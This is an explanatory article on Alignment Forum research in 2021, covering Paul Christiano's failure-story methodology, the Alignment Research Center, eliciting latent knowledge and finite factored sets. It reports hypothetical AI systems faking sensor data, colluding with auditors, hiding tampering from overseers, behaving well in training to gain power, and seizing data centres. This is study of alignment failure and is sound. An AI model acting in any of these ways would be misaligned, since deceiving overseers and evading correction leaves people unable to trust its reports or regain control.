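# The Alignment Forum, January to June 2021: Paul Christiano's research method, the founding of the Alignment Research Center, and finite factored sets

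## The Alignment Forum and its research questions at the start of 2021

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Anyone can read it, but few people can post on it directly. In the first half of 2021, two researchers published work there that had little in common except its aim. Paul Christiano, who had just left the AI company OpenAI, explained how he searches for safe training methods, described a scenario in which people lose control of AI even though all their measurements look good, and announced a new research institute. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a mathematical theory of time and causation called finite factored sets.

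### How the forum worked

The team behind LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site about reasoning, philosophy and AI, built and runs the forum. A test version opened on 10 July 2018 and the forum officially launched on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. By August 2021 several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, by the team's count in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). The team chose a website over a journal because a website publishes immediately, lets readers vote on quality, and makes work easy to link to.

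The forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment without review. They could also promote other people's work by making any LessWrong post or comment appear on the forum. Because of this second power, the team set a high bar for membership. Working professionally on alignment was not enough, and people were likely to be invited only after several existing members had become keen to see their work.

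Non-members wrote on LessWrong. The two sites share a database, so every forum post appears on LessWrong automatically, and anyone with an account there could reply and hope that a member would promote the reply to the forum. Non-members could submit work to the forum itself, with a decision within three days, only from August 2021. A few months earlier, a researcher who had co-written a long review of interpretability papers for the forum complained about the old arrangement in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* and described a refusal of membership after a long and opaque process. The forum's copy of a comment thread from this period shows only what members wrote or promoted, so the full range of objections to a post is in LessWrong's copy.

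Votes give each post a score, called karma, which the Alignment Forum and LessWrong count separately. LessWrong displays both scores, while the forum displays only its own. *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), the post that introduced Garrabrant's theory, has a score of 54 on the forum and 157 in LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index. Moderators also mark a small number of posts, including this one, as "curated" to recommend them to all readers. Neither karma nor curation is peer review. A high score means that voters found a post worth reading, but they can vote without checking its proofs.

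During the test period, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of all the posts they saw. New theoretical alignment work had the highest average, 4.4, followed by machine-learning work at 4.2 and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions at 4.1. Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive averaged 2.2. Christiano's long post about his research method and the new combinatorics of finite factored sets were thus close to what these users had asked for.

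### Intent, outer and inner alignment

"Alignment" has several meanings, and Christiano uses a narrow one. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he defined *intent alignment* as the property that an AI system "is trying to do what you want it to do." This definition concerns intent rather than competence, so a system that tries to help a patient but gets the dose wrong is still aligned. A system is not aligned if it gives the right dose because good behaviour will win it more freedom later.

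Christiano thought the comparison with a bad employee was roughly right, but he expected machines to do nearly all the important thinking, so there might be ten bad employees for every human. People would then struggle to take the work back, partly because nothing else could do it as efficiently and partly because the systems could stop them. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds.

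Researchers often split the problem in two, based on how developers train these systems. Developers choose an objective, a rule that scores behaviour, and adjust the system until its score is high. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing an objective that rewards what people want. A cleaning robot scored on how little dirt a camera can see may learn to push the dirt under the carpet, which is a fault in the scoring. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making sure the trained system pursues the objective, since it may pursue some other goal even if the objective was a good one.

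Christiano gave the inner problem as his answer in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the forum, when a reader asked for the most important thing the field had learned in ten years. He wrote that machine learning will probably produce systems that are trying to do something, and that such a system can perform well in training whatever it is trying to do. He said this gets easier as the system becomes more capable and knowledgeable. One reason is that a system with an unrelated goal, if it understands its situation, can see that performing well in training is the way to gain power it can use later. High training scores are then weak evidence of which goal the system has.

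The boundary between outer and inner alignment is not sharp, and researchers disagree about the definitions. Outer alignment makes most sense for approaches that involve writing down an objective that reflects people's preferences and then optimising it. Other approaches may not include this step.

This research concerned AI well beyond what existed at the time. In May 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, which it described as the most powerful language model to date. Customers could type requests to it in ordinary language, and it could write fluent prose and do many small tasks from a few examples. But as late as December 2021, Christiano told Filan that AI did not much change how people get things done.

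### Three training proposals

By early 2021 Christiano was considering three proposals, each meant to fix a weakness in the previous one. He sketches all three in *My research methodology* (2021).

The simplest approach is human feedback. An AI system might, for example, watch the world through cameras and act through motors. Its developers first train a model to predict the video *V*(*a*) that the cameras will record if the system carries out a plan *a*. People then watch and rate these predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict the rating *R*(*v*) of a video *v*. When the system has to act, it searches for the plan that makes *R*(*V*(*a*)), the predicted rating of the predicted video, as large as possible.

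In this method, people judge outcomes before they happen, based on how they look in a video. They need to know only whether they like a plan's outcome, not how to carry out the plan, so the system can find plans that no person would have thought of. However, the method depends on what a person can see and understand in the video.

Iterated amplification tries to extend that understanding. Suppose someone has to judge a power station plan that is too complicated for any one person to follow. AI assistants could point out consequences the person had missed. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the cooling system will cope in August and whether the budget includes the access road. The assistants answer these, and the person combines their answers into a verdict.

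Developers then train a new model to reach on its own the verdicts that the person and the assistants reached together. The new model becomes the assistant in the next round, where the person can take on harder questions. If *M*₀ is the first assistant and *H* is the person, *M*₁ learns to imitate *H* working with *M*₀, *M*₂ learns to imitate *H* working with *M*₁, and each round should extend good judgement to slightly harder questions. Christiano groups this scheme with several related ones, including debate. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case.

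Both methods need questions that people can answer, or can break into parts that someone can answer. But a model trained on huge quantities of data may learn things that people cannot break down this way. Asking the model directly may not solve this, because developers can train it to answer correctly only where they can recognise a correct answer. A model trained like that may learn to say what a human would say, even where it has learned something more accurate.

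Imitative generalization is a response to this difficulty. Beth Barnes, who had worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, gave the fullest account in January 2021, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Barnes (2021) proposed searching for knowledge that people can read, instead of using a model that they cannot, and letting people apply that knowledge to new cases.

Her example is a set of dog photographs, *D*, labelled by breed. Every husky in *D* happens to stand on snow. A second set, *D′*, has no labels, and some of its huskies stand on grass. An ordinary neural network trained on *D* may learn to label a picture "husky" when the pixels in its lower half are white, a rule that works perfectly on *D* but fails on *D′*. A person would find that rule absurd, and the scheme makes use of that judgment.

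Let *z* be a text of instructions for labelling dogs. The scheme looks for the *z* with the highest value of

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all photographs *x* in *D* with their labels *y*. Both probabilities are human judgements. *P*(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before looking at any labels, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is how likely a person following the instructions thinks it that photograph *x* shows breed *y*. "Huskies are large, fluffy and look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with white at the bottom" do equally well on the second term, since both fit every husky in *D*. The first term separates them. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, prior plus likelihood, with people supplying both parts, which explains the scheme's other name, "learning the prior".

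No one could ask people about every candidate *z* and every photograph, so models stand in for them. Barnes's procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and how plausible various labels are if one assumes the instructions. Two models learn to predict these judgements. In practice people would compare pairs, since few can state a probability directly.
2. A search finds the *z* that scores best according to the two models.
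3. As the search moves into unfamiliar kinds of instructions, people judge samples of those too, and the developers retrain both models on the new judgements.
4. People take the winning instructions and label a sample from *D′*. A third model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The design divides the work so that each model handles only cases that resemble its training data, where machine learning is most reliable. People with the instructions take the risky step of generalising from huskies on snow to huskies on grass. If the models imitate people well, the final answers should approximate what a person would say after studying all of *D*.

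Barnes admits that dog breeds are an easy case, because anyone who needed the labels could buy a guidebook. It is harder to say what *z* should be when the knowledge is of a kind people don't write down. A text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be enormous, and readers might need amplification or debate to navigate it. Barnes suggests instead that *z* could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that one neuron responds to dogs' ears. She imagines a blind person doing the labelling. Written instructions would have to lead that person through arithmetic on individual pixels, whereas an annotated network could indicate a fluffy coat and pointed ears and let them draw the conclusion. The notes might be false. A part labelled "husky detector" might really detect snow, and the hope is that a person who saw it respond only to snow, and not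 to ears or coat, would give that *z* a low prior.

It was an open question whether people could understand notes of this kind well enough to catch such errors in a large network, and Barnes called the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Christiano's March post was about his attempts to break the scheme and the two methods before it.

### Christiano and Garrabrant before 2021

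Christiano came to these proposals from theoretical computer science. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, in the theory group at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his home page, then went to OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. When asked in the forum thread what he was proudest of, Christiano named two things: making training from human feedback more practical and getting colleagues at OpenAI excited about it, and the theoretical work that led to iterated amplification and then to a clear view of its limits. He thought the two kinds of work required much the same underlying skills, although machine learning involves more switching between tasks and theory involves staying with one line of reasoning until a clever idea turns up.

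Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. Dario Amodei, the company's vice-president of research, had announced his departure a month earlier. The day after Christiano announced that he was leaving, a commenter shared the news in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Another reader wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI.

Garrabrant trained in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite things, and by 2021 was a senior researcher at MIRI. In the talk that opens *Finite Factored Sets*, he says he works on alignment by trying to become less confused about intelligence, optimisation and agency, and that his main strategy is to develop a theory of agents embedded in their environment.

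Textbook accounts of decision-making usually place the agent outside the world it acts on, as a player sits outside a video game. A real agent is part of the world, made of the same stuff and smaller than the whole, and other parts of the world may be reasoning about it. Filan uses chess as an example in his introduction to AXRP's episode 9 (2021), an interview with Garrabrant. My guess about your next move influences my move, which influences your next move, which influences the outcome I was guessing about. Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski had described the problems this raises in *Embedded Agency*, one of the first series of posts on the forum in 2018.

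That programme doesn't produce a training method, and Christiano's work can proceed without a new theory of agency. The forum's team still included both *Embedded Agency* and Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* among its four recommended introductions for newcomers.

### The main posts, January to June 2021

- January: Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation*, on the third of the training proposals.
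- 5 March: Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a plan for alignment experiments on existing models.
- 22 March: Christiano's *My research methodology*, on testing training methods by inventing stories of how they fail.
- First half of April: Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, on losing control without a visible disaster.
- April: Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case for concern in six premises.
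- 27 April: Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, introduces his new nonprofit.
- 30 April to 1 May: Christiano's question-and-answer thread.
- 18 May: Garrabrant's *Saving Time*, a preamble to his theory, which MIRI (2021) announced as "a major new result".
- 23 May: Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets*, the edited transcript of his talk.
- 28 May: Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.
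- 4 June: Garrabrant's *Introduction and Factorizations*, the first technical instalment.
- 10 June: Garrabrant's *Orthogonality and Time*, the second instalment.
- 10 and 13 June: two further posts by Christiano on getting honest answers from models.
- 24 June: Filan's interview with Garrabrant.

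## March and April 2021: Christiano's research method and his failure story

In *My research methodology* (March 2021), Christiano set a demanding test for the three training proposals. A training algorithm passed only if nobody could tell a plausible story of how it would produce an *egregiously misaligned* AI system, one that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The algorithm also had to be *competitive*, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unsafe alternative.

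Most ideas for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how they change as they get larger. Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. He conceded that this might be impossible, but aiming for it allows faster work, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Extreme toy cases also become useful, since an algorithm that should work in every plausible case has to work in those too.

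### The procedure

Christiano's research alternates between inventing algorithms and inventing failures:

1. Propose an algorithm.
2. Tell a story in which it turns out egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. If no story comes to mind, specify the algorithm more precisely, which makes it easier to break.
3. Add detail to the story, such as what the model has learned and how it fools people, until the story either looks like something that could happen or contradicts itself or a known fact.
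4. If the story holds, repair the algorithm or design a new one around the difficulty.
5. If no new algorithm comes to mind, go back to the stories and look harder for contradictions. This may mean adding an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out.
6. If that fails too, try to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

If a precise algorithm survives all this, researchers should build it and see how it works.

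One commenter pointed out that programming-language researchers use a similar loop to solve problems of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *P*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* is a training algorithm, *y* is a plausible world, and *P*(*x*, *y*) means that *x* is safe in *y*. Checking every *x* against every *y* is hopeless, so one keeps a short list *Y* of worlds where an earlier *x* failed. One picks an *x*, searches for a *y* where it fails, adds that *y* to *Y*, and then searches for a new *x* that is safe in every world on the list. The loop ends when no failing *y* exists. Christiano's version can only end when people fail to think of one, which is a weaker condition. He said he would then try to write an argument that no failure story is possible.

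### Three rounds of proposals and failures

Human feedback is the first method to fail. The system picks the plan *a* with the highest *R*(*V*(*a*)), the predicted human rating of the predicted video. If the model that predicts the video represents the world more accurately than the raters do, some plans will gain influence in ways that the model represents but no person can see, and the system could use that influence to hack the cameras. Since the rating depends only on the video, a faked recording can score higher than any real future, and the search will find the plan that produces it. In Christiano's examples, the system might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, or send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

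A commenter made the story easier to picture by replacing the people with dim goblins and giving the AI human intelligence. The goblins reward the AI for assembling furniture. The AI switches off its cameras, drags in finished pieces from the office next door, and collects the reward. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic, and they keep restocking the other office without understanding why its furniture disappears.

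Christiano thought that this kind of failure was likely eventually but far from certain. For his purposes it only had to be plausible, so he moved on to iterated amplification, where AI assistants help people judge plans. In the second story, a system watches a lot of video and searches through a huge number of models of physics for one that fits. The model it finds also makes valuable predictions about events off screen, such as what code a computer is running, and nothing else can supply them. But the search is far too large for the trained system to repeat when someone asks it a question, and the intermediate results are too many and too complex to store in its weights, so people can't divide the work of finding the model into pieces for assistants to check.

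The developers fall behind competitors if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, computers outside the cameras' view may be preparing the same fake as before, and the assistants cannot find out.

A commenter named Ofer raised a broader worry about any competitive scheme that relies on helper models. A helper has to be capable enough to be useful, yet simple enough that people can be sure it is safe without another helper, and perhaps no model is both. Ofer used the evolution of humans from the first mammal as an analogy. The first mammal was safe in this sense but useless for the task, while humans might be useful but would not be safe, and evolution seems to have produced nothing in between that met both conditions.

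Imitative generalization, the third proposal, scores each readable body of knowledge *z* by adding log *P*(*z*), which reflects how plausible people find it, to a term for how well people predict the data using it. In his first attempt to break it, Christiano supposed that an AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom and predicts its data by reading the bits directly off the simulated computer that stores them. Any *z* that predicts equally well must contain all those low-level facts. Let *h* be the extra statements that connect atoms to things people care about, such as whether someone has hacked a camera. Adding *h* lowers log *P*(*z*), because each added claim might be false. It doesn't improve the second term, because the data are already predictable without it. The best-scoring *z* therefore leaves out *h*, which people need to judge a plan.

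This story contradicted itself because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and cannot simulate itself in full atomic detail. An AI would have to describe at least some of the world at a rougher, higher level. But that description could still be lower-level than human concepts, or alien to them, and a translation would still not raise the score. Christiano thought this version of the story could probably happen, and he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

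One reader asked why people would not notice that they could not predict anything they cared about, and then have the AI search again. This seems a fair reply to the simplest form of the scheme. Christiano acknowledged that there were many obvious ways to address the problem and claimed only to have broken the most obvious implementations, so his verdict on imitative generalization is less secure than the other two.

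The story is also the least realistic, since real neural networks do not learn tidy simulations of atoms. Christiano answered that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble simple physics or logic, and that he had seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is messy. He doubted that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning.

### The odds, and what would count as a useful failure

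Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that passes his test. Later in the post he defended a 50% chance that the task is possible at all. These are slightly different claims, and he did not separate them carefully. He based the second figure on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions", which came from his own progress over ten years and the observation that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one.

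He admitted that alignment is a much vaguer problem than those, because nobody has defined a "plausible story". His precedent was cryptography, whose early researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned these into exact definitions.

A failure could still be useful if it produced a "hard case", a simple situation in which egregious misalignment looks inevitable. Researchers would then know which further facts about the world any working method must rely on. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter. Even with a good algorithm on paper, he expected the practical work to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. For instance, experiments would have to show whether safe training costs 1.01 times as much as unsafe training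 or 101 times as much.

### Objections to the method

Christiano originally described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange kind of failure. One commenter replied that it seemed entirely normal, because an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power and avoid correction. Another called Christiano's wording bizarre, arguing that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything and that no one could yet write code that would avoid it. This commenter added that a newcomer who read the post might conclude that it happens only if somebody adds unusual code.

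Christiano changed the sentence, though he still felt fine about what he had said. He compared the failure to opening a malicious zip file that makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. This may happen by default without extensive precautions, he thought, but it still seems like something that well-written software should always prevent. He also rejected the step from "the default result of optimising for almost anything" to "the default result of our attempts to build useful AI". A third commenter supported him by noting that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet nearly every finished bridge stands. Someone gave the obvious reply that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do the same for AI.

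The disagreement was only partly about theory. Christiano guessed that his greater hope for new alignment techniques lowered his estimate of the total risk by perhaps 25–50%. More of the disagreement came from his belief that improvised methods would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why the comparison with cryptography did not make Christiano far more pessimistic. A security proof covers only the attacks that its definitions and assumptions describe, so it can miss real ones. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, and that the holes remain because people give security a low priority. He guessed, for example, that experts already knew of a material weakness in the formal security model for SSH, a standard system for logging in to remote computers. He also doubted the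 analogy, because a cryptographer faces an existing attacker, while alignment is more about not creating one. He conceded that concrete cases of experts going wrong in subtle ways might make him more pessimistic. Before using an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever can be proved, and tests in which researchers make the training conditions as bad as their safety argument allows.

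Rohin Shah liked the method but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was strong enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. Years earlier, people had objected that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if its human overseers knew only one of them. Shah thought the later story about unreachable facts was mostly a clearer statement of the same objection. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. But the actual history was much less orderly than the three rounds suggest. He had discussed the translation example in about 2016, still thought in mid-2017 that amplification might work without too many big changes, and decided only by early 2018 that it needed something fundamentally new. He had spent much of that time on applied work and had not been clear on what safety in the worst case required.

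Shah then offered a story that seems to defeat any algorithm. The designers fail to consider some circumstance *C*, the model learns a rule that works everywhere except in *C*, and then *C* happens. Christiano wanted the story to specify the rule and explain why it leads the model to kill people in *C* rather than just make a mistake. He adds such details a limited number of times and then decides whether the story still looks possible. Shah doubted that he could reproduce those decisions himself. I think this is the method's main weakness, since two careful researchers could apply it to the same algorithm and disagree about whether it had failed. Ben Pace, who recommended the post to LessWrong's readers and later called it his favourite by Christiano in a review, also noted how much of it rests on judgement calls.

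### A loss of control that no camera records

On 7 April Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. The AI systems in the story work roughly like the human feedback scheme and fail in the same way, but across a whole economy.

In Christiano's story, AI systems run factories, manage investments, design weapons and build further AI systems. People soon can't tell whether a factory design or an investment argument is sound, so they judge by results, such as whether their savings grow, whether customers like the products, and whether their cities survive in war games. Some systems achieve these results by deception. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from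 the city report that all is well.

People fix each of these problems. They penalise an adviser when they later discover a fraud, correct the audits, audit the auditors, and watch the city by satellite. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually discover and dislike. At first this works, because people understand the world well enough that they would hear about serious trouble. But AI systems gradually take over building the sensors, communications and factories, and their training has only ever rewarded them for making sure that no trouble shows up.

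For some time people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would give up its military position, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts of the consequences. Life is also improving, with beautiful new homes and better products. Warnings stop being useful because a watchdog system trained to find frightening possibilities will always find some. Sceptical AI auditors always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in terms people understand, while other auditors report no problem.

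In Christiano's story, people would prevent any catastrophe that was going to appear on camera, because the forecasts would show it first. The only catastrophe that can still happen is one that never shows up in the reports. Machines insert security holes into sensors or destroy them, seize data centres, and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

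Christiano did not present this story as his prediction. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He thought society would more likely be less competent and fall into chaos much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere until the means of correcting them broke down. The story also assumes about three years between a slightly strange world and one changing beyond recognition. That felt a bit fast to him, and he would worry much less if people had far longer to respond.

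The systems in the story also generalise "correctly", in that they keep pursuing what their training rewarded. This is why he put "outer" in the title. A system that had some unrelated goal and behaved well only to gain power would not need to fake any recordings. It would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled, and the failure would probably come sooner.

A reader asked why no inspection system would earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that the plan would have to be one people wouldn't recognise as bad even after someone had pointed out every catch. It might depend on interactions between computer systems too complicated for anyone to follow, or on new AI systems designed by other AI systems. He said this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. Another reader asked why researchers in the story don't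 use AI to improve alignment. Christiano thought that they do, but he was unsure whether any of these efforts change the basic dynamic.

### Misaligned machines or a misaligned economy

A similar story with a different diagnosis prompted Christiano to publish his own. On 31 March Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, had posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main scenario, companies automate their management to avoid falling behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, forming a "production web" that needs no human input. They supply people with cheap goods for a while, and regulators cannot show that anyone is being harmed. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

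Critch retold this story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers, or banks automating instead of being bypassed, and the ending was the same. He concluded that the cause is competitive pressure to produce, and called it a robust agent-agnostic process because it keeps going no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others continue and the straggler rejoins them, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Aligning or shutting down one AI system might therefore achieve little, so Critch wanted researchers to also work on the rules and incentives under which many systems interact.

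Critch asked Christiano which machines in his story were misaligned. Christiano replied that all of them were, because each searches for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and none cares whether people get what they want. The adviser that buys into a Ponzi scheme can predict that its client will be unhappy months later. An aligned watchdog would explain the risks to people as well as it could. On the production web, Christiano said that a company run by aligned AI could also automate fully and compete at nearly full efficiency. He did not see where it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

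Christiano thought intent alignment would be enough to avoid this danger, though not every danger from AI. Critch had already partly answered that kind of argument in his post, where he calls the two kinds of intervention complementary and arguably both necessary. Competition also matters in Christiano's story, because it stops people from switching the machines off. Both stories would be much less plausible if countries could agree to stop, or if each machine were aligned. The crux is whether companies and governments that *could* use aligned systems would still be driven to uses that ruin everyone.

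### The argument in 2026

By 2026 Christiano thought the repair at the centre of his story, penalising bad behaviour whenever people find it, had become a practical concern. Developers train their models in environments built to penalise misconduct. This may produce a model that behaves well, or one that still seeks reward and has become better at avoiding penalties. He wrote that evidence from the previous few years had only made the second outcome look more likely. A sufficiently powerful model of the second kind would have a reason to stop people from detecting its cheating, and then from regaining control and retraining it. He saw no conceptual gap between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government.

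He was still unsure whether more training of the current kind would make models seek reward consistently. He feared the alternative more: a model with ambitious long-term goals, which might look *better* aligned. Models can already detect when people are evaluating them, and one with the goal of being widely deployed would behave well in every test.

The story's AI auditors have a simpler weakness that requires no deceptive intent. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* argues that similar AI agents can all fail on the same unusual input. If they check one another's work, a person sees several confident systems agree and mistakes their shared error for confirmation. This supports one part of Christiano's story, that AI systems are unreliable checks on each other, but it is not evidence that they would go on to seize the sensors.

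Christiano has also begun to put time frames on his estimates of the danger. When he told Filan in 2021 that alignment failure made the future 10–20% worse in expectation, he added that the worst kind of failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value, so the figure was close to a probability of disaster at any time. In September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His two main reasons were that AI might soon automate AI research and so improve very rapidly, and that developers were training agents to get as much reward as they could, which recent incidents suggested could lead the agents to undermine human control. He said the numbers were meant to convey how big he thought the problem was and had no precise model behind them.

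In November, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI taking over within a year was more like 10% than 1%. This is not necessarily a sharp increase from 4%, which is already slightly closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios. He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

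## From April 2021: the founding and later work of the Alignment Research Center

In late April 2021, Christiano announced that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new nonprofit for research on intent alignment. ARC had no other staff. Christiano planned to start with theory, build a small team around it, and later test the resulting techniques and help AI companies adopt them. He thought there was a good chance the work would bring big improvements in alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading companies would then use them.

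Christiano explained the move a few days later in his question-and-answer thread. He left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on more theoretical problems. He would probably have gone sooner, but he ended up managing the alignment team after a colleague, Geoffrey Irving, left. Many of the people he used to talk to there had also left. He still recommended OpenAI to anyone who wanted to apply alignment methods to the best current models. He saw a reasonable chance that people would fail at alignment just because they did a poor job at the critical time, and he thought strong applied teams were the best protection against that.

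Christiano hoped to hire about two researchers in 2021 and then double the staff every year or two, and he said he would be surprised if he wanted to stop below ten people. ARC has grown more slowly. Its current staff list has five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations, although a second team left to form a separate organisation.

A reader asked Christiano which important truth few people around him accepted. He answered that there was about a 50–50 chance of finding an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks, on paper, as if it should simply work. He said his colleagues doubted this but were "still excited for you to try".

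He also said that COVID had made him more pessimistic about how competently society would handle AI. He had hoped that society would be unusually competent once a problem was visibly doing enormous economic damage, but it had not been.

### Honest answers and the guarded diamond

ARC's first technical problem came from the failures of human feedback and iterated amplification. In these failures, an AI system may internally represent tampering that people watching a video cannot see. Christiano wanted a way to train the system to report it to them.

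He published several posts on this in May and June, including *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* and *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. They address the problem that had already motivated imitative generalization: a model trained on questions whose answers people can check may learn to say what a person would say, even when it has more accurate information.

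In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned this into ARC's first large report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. "Latent" knowledge means information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not output. In their running example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. A part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People watch the forecast video and approve the actions if the diamond is still there at the end.

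Suppose a thief takes the diamond and places a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks perfect, but the predictor may well represent the theft internally, since it had to work out what would happen in the room to forecast the picture. So the developers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They want a *direct translator*, which finds how the predictor represents the diamond's location and reports it in words. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. Both answer every training question correctly, but when the camera shows the fake picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

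The report then goes through proposals and counterexamples, following Christiano's research method. One proposal is to prefer reporters that need little computation. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole chain of inference from the video, whereas a direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, so it should need less computation. The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are nothing like human ones. It might model the vault in terms that have no simple connection to "diamond" or "thief", and translating from them could take more computation than imitating a person, because human reasoning has limited complexity. Preferring reporters that need less computation would then select the dishonest human simulator.

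No proposal in the report survived every counterexample. It is unclear how much this matters, since a real predictor might use quite human concepts. On its website, ARC concedes that its research method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but says the method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly.

### The turn to heuristic arguments

In 2022 ARC switched to an approach it calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms had proved hard, and the new approach could detect the theft without doing so. In ordinary training cases, the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is in the vault. If developers had an explanation of how the predictor arrives at "the camera will show a diamond" in those cases, they could check whether the same explanation applies to a new case. If the picture were fake, the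 predictor would reach the same forecast by a different route, and the system could raise an alarm even if nobody understood either route.

The scheme needs a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to use. A mathematical proof would do, but proving anything useful about a large neural network is usually hopeless. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed something weaker than a proof. When mathematicians cannot prove anything about a quantity, they estimate it by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and the proposal starts from this practice.

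A *heuristic argument* revises an estimate by pointing out some structure that the previous estimate ignored, and a later argument can revise it again. Prime numbers provide a good example. Near one million, about one whole number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of *x* and of *x* + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about once in 13.8², or 191, tries. But if *x* is odd, so is *x* + 2, which doubles the chance to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127, because *x* and *x* + 2 can never both be multiples of 3, so more pairs contain a multiple of 3 than if the two were unrelated. Doing the same for larger primes gives about 1 in 145, which agrees well with actual counts. Each of these steps is a heuristic argument, and none of them proves anything about how many such pairs exist.

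ARC wanted an algorithm that would do the same for neural networks. It would take a network and a set of such arguments and return a *mechanistic estimate*, a prediction of the network's behaviour deduced from its structure. But for some time ARC had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough.

### Competing with sampling

ARC adopted such a standard in 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC aims to do at least as well by deduction, with the same amount of computation.

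The post connects this to a simple safety scheme. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for situations in which the model is likely to produce a catastrophe, and train it to behave better in them. The scheme has two problems: a cleverer model may fool the detector, and catastrophes may be so rare that sampling never finds one. The new aim concerns the second problem.

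Suppose that the detector sounds only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The chance of an alarm is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

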